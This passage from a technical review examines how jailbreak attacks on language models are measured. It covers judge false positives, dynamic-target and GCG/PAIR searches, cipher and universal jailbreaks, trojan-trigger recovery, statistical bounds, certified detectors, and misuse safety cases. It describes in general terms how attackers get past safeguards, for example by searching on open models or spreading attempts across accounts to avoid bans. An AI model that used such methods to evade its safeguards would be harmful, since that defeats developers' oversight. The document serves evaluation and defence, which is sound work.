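A search can easily find some judge errors. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when judging ordinary question answering, accepted up to 35% of answers that consisted only of punctuation. Safety judges receive different instructions, so this figure doesn't apply directly to them, but it shows that a judge can accept text with no content.

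Human ratings in the audit did not rise as the attacks progressed, which fits Beyer and colleagues' finding that attacks mainly suppress refusals. The labellers saw only flagged answers, so an attack could still have produced harmful answers more often over time without making each one worse.

### The judge in the dynamic-target study

These problems could affect the 100% success rate that *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* reports against forty models. Xiu and colleagues use GPT-4o both to choose targets and to score success, and they count the best answer over all rounds. They address the risk of false successes in three ways.

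First, success depends on nearly the same five-part score that selects the targets, with the answer's coherence ($C$) in place of its feasibility. With harmfulness ($H$), relevance ($R$), usefulness ($U$) and absence of refusal ($A$) also rated from 0 to 1, the final score is

$$0.4\,H + 0.15\,(R + U + A + C),$$

and an answer succeeds at 0.6 or more. Second, a filter rejects degenerate text, such as answers made only of punctuation or answers in which a single word makes up more than 30% of the text. This would stop the punctuation trick. Third, Xiu and colleagues compared some of the scores with their own judgment and found them consistent, but they give no sample size or error rate for these checks.

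They say an answer needs a high score on all five properties, but the formula doesn't require this. An answer with a harmfulness score of 0 and full marks for everything else gets exactly 0.6 and passes. A helpful answer to a harmless reading of the request could come close to that.

With unlimited rounds, any constant false-positive rate will eventually produce a 100% success rate, even against a model that no prompt can break. A false-positive rate of 2.2% per round would by itself give a median of 31 rounds to success, which is the median Xiu and colleagues report for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. But the median was below ten rounds for 31 of the forty models, and for several it was one. False positives alone could explain a median of one only if the judge marked at least half of all harmless answers as successes. Most of the quick successes are therefore probably real, but the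 slow ones need checking.

For comparison, Xiu and colleagues scored several older attacks, including GCG and AdvPrefix, with the same judge, but only the dynamic attack had used that judge during its search, so only it could have adapted to the judge's errors. Scoring with an independent judge that was not used in the search would remove this advantage. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using one where possible.

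Since judges share many errors, the second judge should also work differently from the first. Davis and colleagues built one that is given only the answer and reconstructs the request it would satisfy. The judge then compares this reconstruction with five similar but different requests, and counts a success only if the reconstruction matches the original request in most of the comparisons. For I-GCG, a later version of GCG, an ordinary yes-or-no judge gave success rates from 6% to 88%, depending on which language model did the judging. The new method narrowed the range to 36–48%. Each language model also guided its own run of the attack, so the ranges don't come from judging alone. The new method also misses more harm, because a harmful answer may reveal too little to reconstruct the request.

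Even when the judge is independent, an evaluator needs human labels for random samples of both the answers it passes and the answers it rejects. The evaluator needs both samples to estimate the judge's two error rates for the specific attack and model.

Xiu and colleagues also found evidence that fixed-target tests overstate attack success. After they filtered the older attacks' answers, valid harmful outputs remained for only 26% to 54% of the prompts, depending on the attack. They conclude that a substantial part of these attacks' nominal success came from poor or degenerate text, especially for GCG and AdvPrefix. These percentages are also uncertain because they depend on the same GPT-4o judge.

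### Whether the answers are any use

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give wrong information, which the labels in the audit would count as a success. Few evaluators can check whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and then jailbreaking them. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost,

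$$\frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}},$$

counting only questions that the model answered. PAIR cost up to 92% of the accuracy in mathematics, while filling the prompt with examples of compliance cost little. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

More recent models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice questions mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Much of the difference between models arises because nineteen of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode. Zhu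 and colleagues also reported each jailbreak's result with the best of ten ways of asking, since a determined attacker might try several and use the best.

GCG barely reduced accuracy on any of these models. A GCG suffix that really overcomes a refusal may therefore leave the quality of the answer intact, so it is unsafe to dismiss fixed-target successes as useless. However, tests with known answers measure how much ability a model retains, not whether a given harmful answer is correct.

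### The direction of the net error

A fixed-target test can both miss harm that a better search would find and count harmless answers as harmful. Which error is larger depends on the model. For example, suppose the judge from *ATTCK-R* scores one answer per request from each of two hypothetical models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-attacker rate | 60% | 10% |
| Requests that the fixed-target attack really breaks | 25% | 4% |
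| Measured success rate | 30% | 15% |

In both cases, the measured rate is higher than the attack's true success rate. It still understates the first model's vulnerability by 30 points, but it overstates the second's by 5. A fixed-target test can therefore understate or overstate a model's vulnerability overall.

If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates, solving the earlier formula for $\alpha$ gives

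$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}},$$

which recovers the 25% and the 4%. These corrected rates are lower bounds again, apart from sampling error. The correction cannot recover the 60% and the 10%, because those depend on prompts that the attack never found.

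## What a failed attack says about the worst case

Since no correction can account for prompts that an attack never found, it is tempting to argue that strong attacks failed, so no attack succeeds. That argument needs four premises:

1. The attacks failed on every request in the test.
2. If a working prompt existed for any of those requests, one of the attacks would have found it.
3. If an attack had found one, the judge would have recorded a success.
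4. Requests outside the test would have given the same result.

Only the first premise is an observation. The audits of judges already give reason to doubt the third, and the fourth depends on how the evaluator chose the requests. The argument depends mainly on the second, which is a claim about the attacks rather than the model. A successful attack doesn't need that premise to show that a working prompt exists, as long as the judge was right about the answer.

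### Searches that miss what is there

Planted weaknesses allow a direct check of the second premise because they are known to exist. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, the models contained trojans, hidden behaviours that are set off by a secret phrase called a trigger. Maloyan reports a search for triggers in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, with full access to its parameters. The search found substitute phrases that set off the hidden behaviour about 99% of the time, but it recovered only about 17% of the true triggers, against 14% for a baseline. It showed that the models were vulnerable but missed most of the inputs that were certain to work.

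A search can also fail because of small technical choices. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked Llama 3 8B behind a filter that blocks improbable text. They used 50 AdvBench requests and averaged three runs. Each of the middle four rows changes one thing about the 100-step attack in the first row.

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
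|---|---|
| Standard version, 100 steps | 88% |
| Ignores the filter during the search | 8% |
| Lets the suffix split into different tokens in the final test | 9% |
| Starts every request from the same suffix | 36% |
| Uses gradients to choose tokens | 43% |
| Standard version, up to 500 steps | 99% |

The mistake in the third row is easy to make, because an extra space can change how a text splits into tokens, so the model reads something other than the suffix the search optimised. Luck matters too, since the version with gradients succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of requests in its three runs. Chen and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so the true rates are probably lower, but they applied the same rule to every row. An evaluator who had made either of the first two changes would have seen the attack fail almost every time.

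### Why absence is hard to prove

An algorithm that always found a working prompt when one exists would make the second premise true, but the NP-hardness theorem of Wang and colleagues makes an efficient one unlikely if nothing restricts the network. They prove that a method for finding the best input to any network would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic.

A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". For example:

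$$(X_1 \lor X_2 \lor X_3) \land (\lnot X_1 \lor \lnot X_2 \lor X_3).$$

To turn a formula into a network, Wang and colleagues write true as 1 and false as 0, so the negation of $x$ is $1-x$. For each clause, the network adds its three values and limits the sum to at most 1, using

$$s(v) = \max(0, v) - \max(0, v-1).$$

The result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network outputs minus the sum of these results. With $k$ clauses, an input with output $-k$ exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. In the example, the input (1, 1, 0) satisfies only the first clause and gives −1, while (1, 0, 0) satisfies both and gives −2.

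Wang and colleagues then place this small network inside a language model. If the scores of all the other tokens stay constant, the attack's loss depends only on the small network's output, so finding the best prompt would solve the formula. No known method solves every 3-SAT problem in time that grows only polynomially with the formula's length, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP.

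The theorem doesn't show that any particular model is hard to attack. It covers networks built to encode a difficult formula, which developers do not train. Hardness also describes the worst instances, and many formulas are easy to solve. An attacker can do well without a method that works on every network. PAIR, for instance, succeeded on 98% of the requests to Qwen3-4B within ten steps.

The theorem also does not show that a model is safe, since a prompt that is hard to find still exists. If anything, it suggests that the evaluator's task is harder than the attacker's. An attacker who finds a working prompt can prove it works by running the model once. Similarly, the values that satisfy a formula are a short proof that it can be satisfied, but nobody knows a general way to give short proofs that a formula cannot be satisfied. An evaluator who wants to prove that no prompt works faces the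 same difficulty.

### No successes in a hundred trials

Although failed attacks can't establish absence, they can support a statistical claim. Suppose an attack has a chance $p$ of success on a request drawn at random from some source. The probability of no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

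For 100 trials the bound is 2.95%. To get it below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 trials without a success.

The bound holds only for independent trials. If the 100 trials were ten attempts on each of ten requests, and a request that failed once always failed, there would be only ten independent results, and the bound would be 26%. A judge that misses 15% of harmful answers also raises the bound, to about 3.5% for 100 independent trials.

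The bound also covers only the attack that the evaluator ran. The direct BEAST search against SecAlign failed on all 20 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 14% on its success rate. When BEAST followed the checkpoints, it succeeded on 80% of the tasks. These results don't conflict, because the two searches are different attacks with different success rates. More failed trials of the direct search would have lowered its bound towards zero without revealing anything about the checkpoint-guided search.

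### How much a failure should change a belief

How much a failed attack should lower a tester's estimate of the danger depends on how often the attack would have succeeded if the model were vulnerable. In the SecAlign test on Llama 3, ordinary GCG with the larger step budget broke 12% of the tasks, although working suffixes existed for at least 88%. It therefore found a suffix for at most 14% of the tasks that had one. If we initially give a working suffix a 50% chance of existing, a failure by this attack leaves that chance at 46% or more. A failure by an attack that finds 90% of existing suffixes would lower it to 9%.

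Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point in general form. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one run of a test finds harm in a dangerous model, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. After $n$ independent runs without a finding, the odds that the model is dangerous change by the factor

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

If $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is 10%, one clean run divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If both are 90%, a clean run leaves those odds unchanged, despite the attack's high success rate. Kaur concludes that evaluators should value a test for how well it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones.

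When harmful answers are rare, a fixed list of prompts is poor at distinguishing dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by only 23%, which is hardly any evidence. If the acceptable rate is still half the dangerous rate, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful answers can't halve the odds once the dangerous rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000.

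These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Repeating a weak attack helps if it fails through bad luck. But if it fails because it has the wrong goal, the next run will probably fail for the same reason, and multiplying the factors overstates the evidence.

### Small chances and repeated attempts

A model can be easy to break even if each attempt rarely succeeds, because an attacker can try again. If the success rate were 2.95%, the upper bound after 100 failures, another 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance is only 1% in 100 attempts but 63% in 10,000.

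*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect without any jailbreak. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT list to five models and took 10,000 random answers to each. The table shows the share of requests with at least one answer that the judge marked as harmful.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
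|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge's false positives. With 10,000 answers per request, a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would by itself give 63% of requests at least one false success. In the earlier audit, human labellers rejected most of the answers that StrongREJECT's judge flagged. For 82% of requests to Olmo, the judge flagged none of the 10,000 answers, so its false positives on that model must have been very rare, though they could be more common with other models.

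An average success rate isn't enough to predict such growth, because requests differ. If every request has a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts break 63% of them. If one request in a hundred breaks on every attempt and the other 99 never break, the average is the same but 100 attempts break only 1%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* therefore gives each request its own success probability $\theta$ and models the spread with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The expected success rate after $N$ attempts is

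$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^N\right].$$

If the success rate per attempt averages 1% across requests but is close to zero for most of them (a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9), 100 attempts on each request break about 22% of requests. The evaluator fits the distribution to the results of a few attempts per request, then uses it to predict the result of many more.

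### Forecasting rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting failures that have not yet appeared in a test. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even if every answer so far was harmless. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those.

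It first converts each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Results from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggest that the highest scores follow a straight line. If $\psi_n$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The logarithm of this probability shrinks in magnitude by a quarter when $n$ increases tenfold. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, one prompt in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of at least 0.56%, and one in 100,000 will have at least 2.1%.

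The test prompts asked Claude models for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts based on 900 prompts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

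Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific text, which takes little compute but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers instead. It was used to predict whether some prompt would produce the behaviour in more than half of the model's answers to that prompt, and the predictions were correct 75% of the time.

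Angell and colleagues make such probabilities cheaper to measure by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They alter its internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If $P$ is the original model's probability for an answer, $Q$ the altered model's, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers to prompt $x$ is

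$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers 0.01% of the time and the altered model 20% of the time, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as probable in the altered model. About 100 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/2,000, which gives an estimate of 0.01%. A sample of 500 answers from the original model has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. Functional homotopy also weakens the model to reach rare answers, but it does so to find a new prompt, while this method measures the probability of those answers for a given prompt.

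Both kinds of forecast assume that future prompts resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues left out attackers who adjust their prompts to the model. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore use a forecast to anticipate failures under ordinary use or a known kind of attack, but not to set an upper limit on what an optimised prompt could do.

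### The requests that take longest

Some requests also take far more rounds than others before the search finds a prompt that works. In Xiu and colleagues' study of the dynamic-target attack on 40 models, the attack eventually succeeded on every request, but on 30 of the models at least one request needed more than 30 rounds. The hardest request, on MiMo-7B-RL, took 926 rounds, although the median for that model was two.

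A test capped at 30 rounds would have recorded those requests as safe. How much this changes the success rate depends on the model. When Xiu and colleagues capped the number of rounds in a test on four models, the attack still succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests. The cap barely affects the rate for those models, but it is enough to wrongly classify some requests as safe. On GPT-OSS 20B, where the median was 31 rounds, the cap would have classified about half the requests as safe.

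Evaluators can't use early results to set a safe limit on the number of rounds. On 39 of the models, 402 rounds would have been enough for all 100 requests, but nobody could have known that in advance, and another hundred requests might include a harder one. The slowest successes are also the most likely to be judge errors, so an evaluator who wants to cite the 926-round result should first read the model's answer to check that the attack succeeded.

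### Guarantees that cover every input

Unlike a failed search, formal verification can prove that no allowed input makes a network violate a required property. It does this by expressing the network and the property as mathematical constraints. Chen and colleagues note that exact verification is hard to scale to modern networks. The property also needs a precise definition, and nobody has one for harm, so a proof has to use a stand-in such as a detector's verdict or a particular word.

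Certification can bring back the weakness of a fixed target. Chen and colleagues discuss one option, certifying that the model will not output "sure". This would rule out attacks that need the word, but they point out that it doesn't apply to attackers who aim for something else.

They concentrate instead on certifying a detector that reads the request. Their method, randomized smoothing, makes many randomly altered copies of a request and uses the share that the detector flags. In one version, the noise hides each token with probability $\beta$. Suppose the detector flags a share $p$ of the copies of a harmful request, and an attacker changes $d$ of its tokens. With probability $\beta^d$ the noise hides every changed token, and the detector then reads exactly what it would have read without the attack. Even if every other copy now escapes, the flagged share is at least

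$$p - (1 - \beta^d).$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the detector flags 99.9% of copies, changing any two tokens leaves at least 0.9% of them flagged. This holds for every choice of replacement tokens, including those no attack has tried. For three changed tokens, the bound is zero.

Chen and colleagues used a related version that replaces tokens at random to certify a GPT-4o detector against changes to an average of 2.02 tokens anywhere in an AdvBench request. For a Llama 3 8B detector facing changes in and around an appended block of padding, the average was 6.41 tokens. Both averages are below the roughly twenty tokens that GCG usually controls.

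The certificates depend on a very low alarm threshold. The smoothed detector raises the alarm if it flags as few as 4.6 copies in 100,000. At a threshold of 10% or 50%, the average number of certified changes fell to zero. For a request exactly at the low threshold, the detector would have to check about 65,000 copies to have a 95% chance of flagging even one. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary prompts, but have no independent estimate of how often it would block harmless requests.

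Guarantees that cover more changed tokens may not make sense for short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that changing about three tokens is typically enough to remove a request's harmful meaning, so a correct detector should then stop flagging it. An attacker can also rewrite the whole request and keep its meaning, which a guarantee limited to a few changed tokens doesn't cover.

Erasure filters, proposed by Kumar and colleagues in 2023, give a simpler guarantee against suffixes. To guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the filter removes up to 20 tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time. It checks the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if any of the 21 looks harmful. One of them is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful on its own, no suffix of that length can get it through. The guarantee doesn't cover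 harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise, and the extra checks give it more chances to block a harmless prompt. Chen and colleagues add that a short suffix can change what a request means, so blocking every continuation may be wrong.

Certificates are especially useful for defences that rely on randomness. Chen and colleagues' attack failed on 62% to 88% of requests against three randomized defences, but it broke every request against nearly all the deterministic ones. They suspect that the randomness obstructs the search much as gradient masking does, and that many working suffixes remain. The failed attack gives an upper bound on robustness and a certificate gives a lower bound, and for these defences the two bounds are still far apart.

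### A claim with a stated attack and budget

Failed attacks support a narrower claim, that no attack of a stated class succeeded within a stated budget. For example, an evaluator might report, "We ran GCG once on each of 100 requests drawn at random from this list, using 20-token suffixes and 500 steps, and the judge marked none of the answers as harmful." If the trials were independent, the evaluator can add that the procedure's success rate on the whole list is probably below 3%.

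"Suffix attacks do not work on this model" is a much broader claim, because it covers targets, starting points and longer searches that the evaluator did not try. A test usually includes only some of the attacks in a class, so the claim should name the versions that the evaluator ran. It must also state the budget, because a longer search may succeed where a shorter one failed. On GPT-OSS 20B, the dynamic-target attack failed on about half of the requests within 30 rounds but succeeded on all of them within 402.

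## Attack baselines in safety cases

A test can show that no attack of a stated class succeeded within a stated budget. To justify releasing a model, a developer has to argue from that result to a claim about harm, and a safety case sets out the steps of that argument.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case breaks one broad claim into narrower, checkable ones. Arguments explain why the narrow claims together imply the broad one, and evidence supports the narrowest claims. For misuse, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes inability cases, which argue that the model lacks the skills to give dangerous help, from control cases, which accept that the model has those skills and rely on safeguards. Jailbreak tests matter mainly for control cases.

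Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a case based on safeguards for a hypothetical developer. Its top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
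- As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

Red-teaming results support the claim about the route to harm only if the test was conservative, meaning that its errors make the risk look higher than it is. Clymer and colleagues say this requires test requests that resemble a real attacker's and safeguards no stronger than the deployed ones. The testers must on average be more skilled than novices, with at least the same resources and a good reason to try hard. The model must also behave in the test as it does in use. For some of these conditions, the only evidence in the example is expert judgment.

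The example builds on *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The evidence can come from red teaming, existing sets of prompts or automated attacks, and the Institute wants third parties to gather or assess some of it. None of the steps specifies a particular attack, so the developer must also justify its choice of attack.

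Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing as part of evaluations that reflect the state of the art. The article does not specify a search budget or an attack, but GCG in its 2023 form would be hard to present as the state of the art.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

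In Clymer and colleagues' procedure, experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, in any order, with any wording and over any number of conversations. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had got the model to answer by a given time.

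Account bans need separate treatment, because constantly banning the red-teamers would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. The developer instead tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time it would take to replace it. A second red team measures that time by trying to get round the service's identity checks.

The developer then puts the measured time into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is

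$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ the expected damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time $t$, and $f(t)$ the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest. The assistant's contribution is the difference between $R$ with the safeguarded assistant and $R$ with no assistant at all. (The paper's formula for the case with no assistant contains the success curve for an unguarded one, evidently by mistake.)

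The red team's result enters through $p$. Suppose an attacker without safeguards in the way makes $Q$ useful requests a week, so that $r$ requests take $r/Q$ weeks. If getting round the safeguards for those requests takes a further $E(r)$ weeks, then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

In this model, safeguards only cause delay. They reduce the risk because some attackers give up before they finish.

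### Halving the measured effort

In an invented example, twenty people a year start a harmful project that takes 60 answers from the assistant, or 60 weeks of work without it. If the assistant has no safeguards, they get six answers a week and finish in ten weeks. Anyone who finishes has a 5% chance of success, so there would be one successful attack a year if nobody gave up. The share of people who persist for at least $t$ weeks is $e^{-t/10}$. The developer will accept at most 0.05 additional attacks a year, or one every twenty years.

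The red team needs half a week per request to bypass the safeguards, which adds 30 weeks. The last row of the table shows the result if the true time is half that.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Share who persist | Attacks per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 0.2% | 0.002 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 36.8% | 0.368 | 0.365 |
| Safeguards that cost 30 weeks | 40 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 0.016 |
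| Safeguards that cost 15 weeks | 25 | 8.2% | 0.082 | 0.080 |

The risk added by the assistant is well below the threshold if a real attacker needs 30 weeks, as the red team did, but it is five times as high and above the threshold if the attacker needs only 15. The risk reaches the threshold at about 19.5 weeks, so the safety case fails if the red team took just over one and a half times as long as a real attacker would.

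Better attacks have produced gains of that size. For example, the REINFORCE objective raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 35% to 73%. If attempts were independent, that would cut the average number of attempts per success from 2.9 to 1.4. Each attempt used more computation, but the uplift model measures the attacker's time.

The conclusion depends just as much on how patient attackers are, which the developer has to estimate from expert opinion. If the share of attackers who persist fell more slowly, for example as $10/t$, the assistant would add 0.083 attacks a year even with the full 30 weeks. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details.

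The same example shows that a short failed attack is weak evidence for a safety case. Suppose a red team works for four weeks and gets nothing. The developer then knows only that the safeguards delay this team by at least four weeks. This is because the first success might be a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on almost any request, and the other 59 answers could then follow with little further effort. With a four-week delay, the assistant would still add 0.24 attacks a year, far above the threshold. To support the claim without extrapolating, the team would have to search for about 20 weeks without success.

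### The baseline and the four faults

In a safety case, an attack baseline is the one attack whose failure or cost the developer uses to estimate how real attackers would fare. It may be an automated search such as GCG, a paid red team or a public bounty. Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". For claims about safeguards, that soundness depends largely on the baseline.

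Even a skilled red team can be a poor baseline if the developer averages its results. Suppose nine red-teamers each need 40 weeks to get past the safeguards and the tenth needs two. The average is about 36 weeks, but if the tenth has found a universal jailbreak and posts it online, every novice can use it at once. The baseline then has to represent the best attacker who shares their methods, and that attacker may be much better than the average novice.

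The four faults of a test affect the safety claim by distorting the measured effort. An attack with the wrong goal spends time on prompts that produce an affirmative opening but no harmful content, and the developer counts that time as a barrier to real attackers. Human testers can have the wrong goal too. If a bounty paid only for universal jailbreaks, its results would be little evidence of how much effort an attacker needs to get three harmful answers.

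Safeguards also look harder to evade than they are when red-teamers have no partial successes to guide their search. Clymer and colleagues reduce this problem by telling red-teamers the score of every answer they submit, so that they can build on answers that partly succeed. A tester who sees only refusals can't do this, whereas a real attacker may be able to practise on an open model with weaker safeguards.

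Searching too little for jailbreaks matters more for a service than for a laboratory test, because a deployed model faces far more people for far longer. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue after release, with months for each search and money to buy jailbreaks on black markets, where a novice could also buy them.

A faulty grader can make the estimated time to evade the safeguards too long or too short. If the grader misses half of the useful answers, the red team needs about twice as long for each recorded success. An evasion that takes 15 weeks then appears to take 30, which is enough to reverse the conclusion in the example. If the grader accepts useless answers, the safeguards look easier to evade than they are. That error is conservative, but it could keep a safe model off the market.

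The other three faults all lengthen the measured time and lower the estimated risk, so a weak attack baseline undermines the claim that the test was conservative. Adding more requests or graders does not fix this.

### What developers report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a long section on known chemical and biological weapons. The main safeguards for Anthropic's stronger models are classifiers that block dangerous inputs and outputs in real time. The evidence that they work comes partly from a bug bounty, in which approved hackers get free access to a version of the service and try to obtain informative answers to eight harmful biology questions. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and less for narrower ones, and an automated grader rates how informative the answers are. More than 100 hackers a month have taken part on average since May 2025. The description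 of the bounty does not give the hours they spent, so a reader cannot draw an evasion curve from it.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledges that this expectation may be wrong, and that it would be less confident if a single session could provide most of the help.

The report says that Anthropic has not become aware of a publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, where "publicly known" means easy to find with an internet search. It does not claim that none exists. Anthropic's contractors also found none on private markets, but the report notes that they may have failed to reach the places where jailbreaks circulate. An earlier report had predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At those rates, an attacker who needed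 help on thirty separate days would take 150 to 300 days. The bounty and outside red teams did find jailbreaks, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped. The current report rates the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

An untested route undermined this assessment more than any reported jailbreak did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's August risk report disclosed that the biological classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The August report also downgraded the February verdict. In the structure of Clymer and colleagues, this is a failure of the claim that safeguards stay in place. Even the strongest attack on the guarded service could not have revealed it.

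OpenAI used a much stronger attack baseline before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method instead, and their comments changed the final procedure. For models behind its own service, OpenAI gave some testers versions both with and without safeguards. The testers signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published.

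### How strong an adversary to assume

Cryptographers assume an adversary stronger than any they expect to meet. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key, and cryptographers have designed ciphers on that principle since. Nasr and colleagues' call for very large search budgets reflects a similar view. Attackers improve and secrets leak, so a safeguard that withstands only today's attackers may not last. White-box access also helps testers distinguish a robust model from one that only makes successful attacks harder to find.

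Cryptography can use this standard because each additional bit of key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key, while adding almost no work for the user. No known safeguard for language models has that property. Nearly every model fails when judged by the strongest available attacks, as all forty did in the dynamic-target study. By Kaur's reasoning, a test that safe and dangerous systems both fail cannot distinguish between them. A developer who followed the standard strictly could not justify releasing any capable model, even one that nobody could misuse in practice.

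Opponents argue that a white-box result is weak evidence about a service that monitors its users, limits their requests, bans accounts and patches weaknesses. Suppose a monitor flags one failed attempt in a hundred, and the service bans an account after five flags. An account then lasts about 500 attempts. A standard GCG run makes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each), so a search of that size would use up about 512 accounts on a single request. Each new account also requires another identity check.

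This protection works against long searches on the service itself. But PAIR often succeeds within ten steps, and ten attempts have a 90% chance of raising no flag under the same rules. An attacker can also search on an open model and send only the finished prompt, which worked for most requests when Xiu and colleagues tried it on Kimi K2. A specialist may also publish the best attack, which a novice could then use without any skill.

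Records of real misuse could help show how capable attackers are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. Such records are one-sided in the same way as attack tests, because they include only misuse that somebody noticed.

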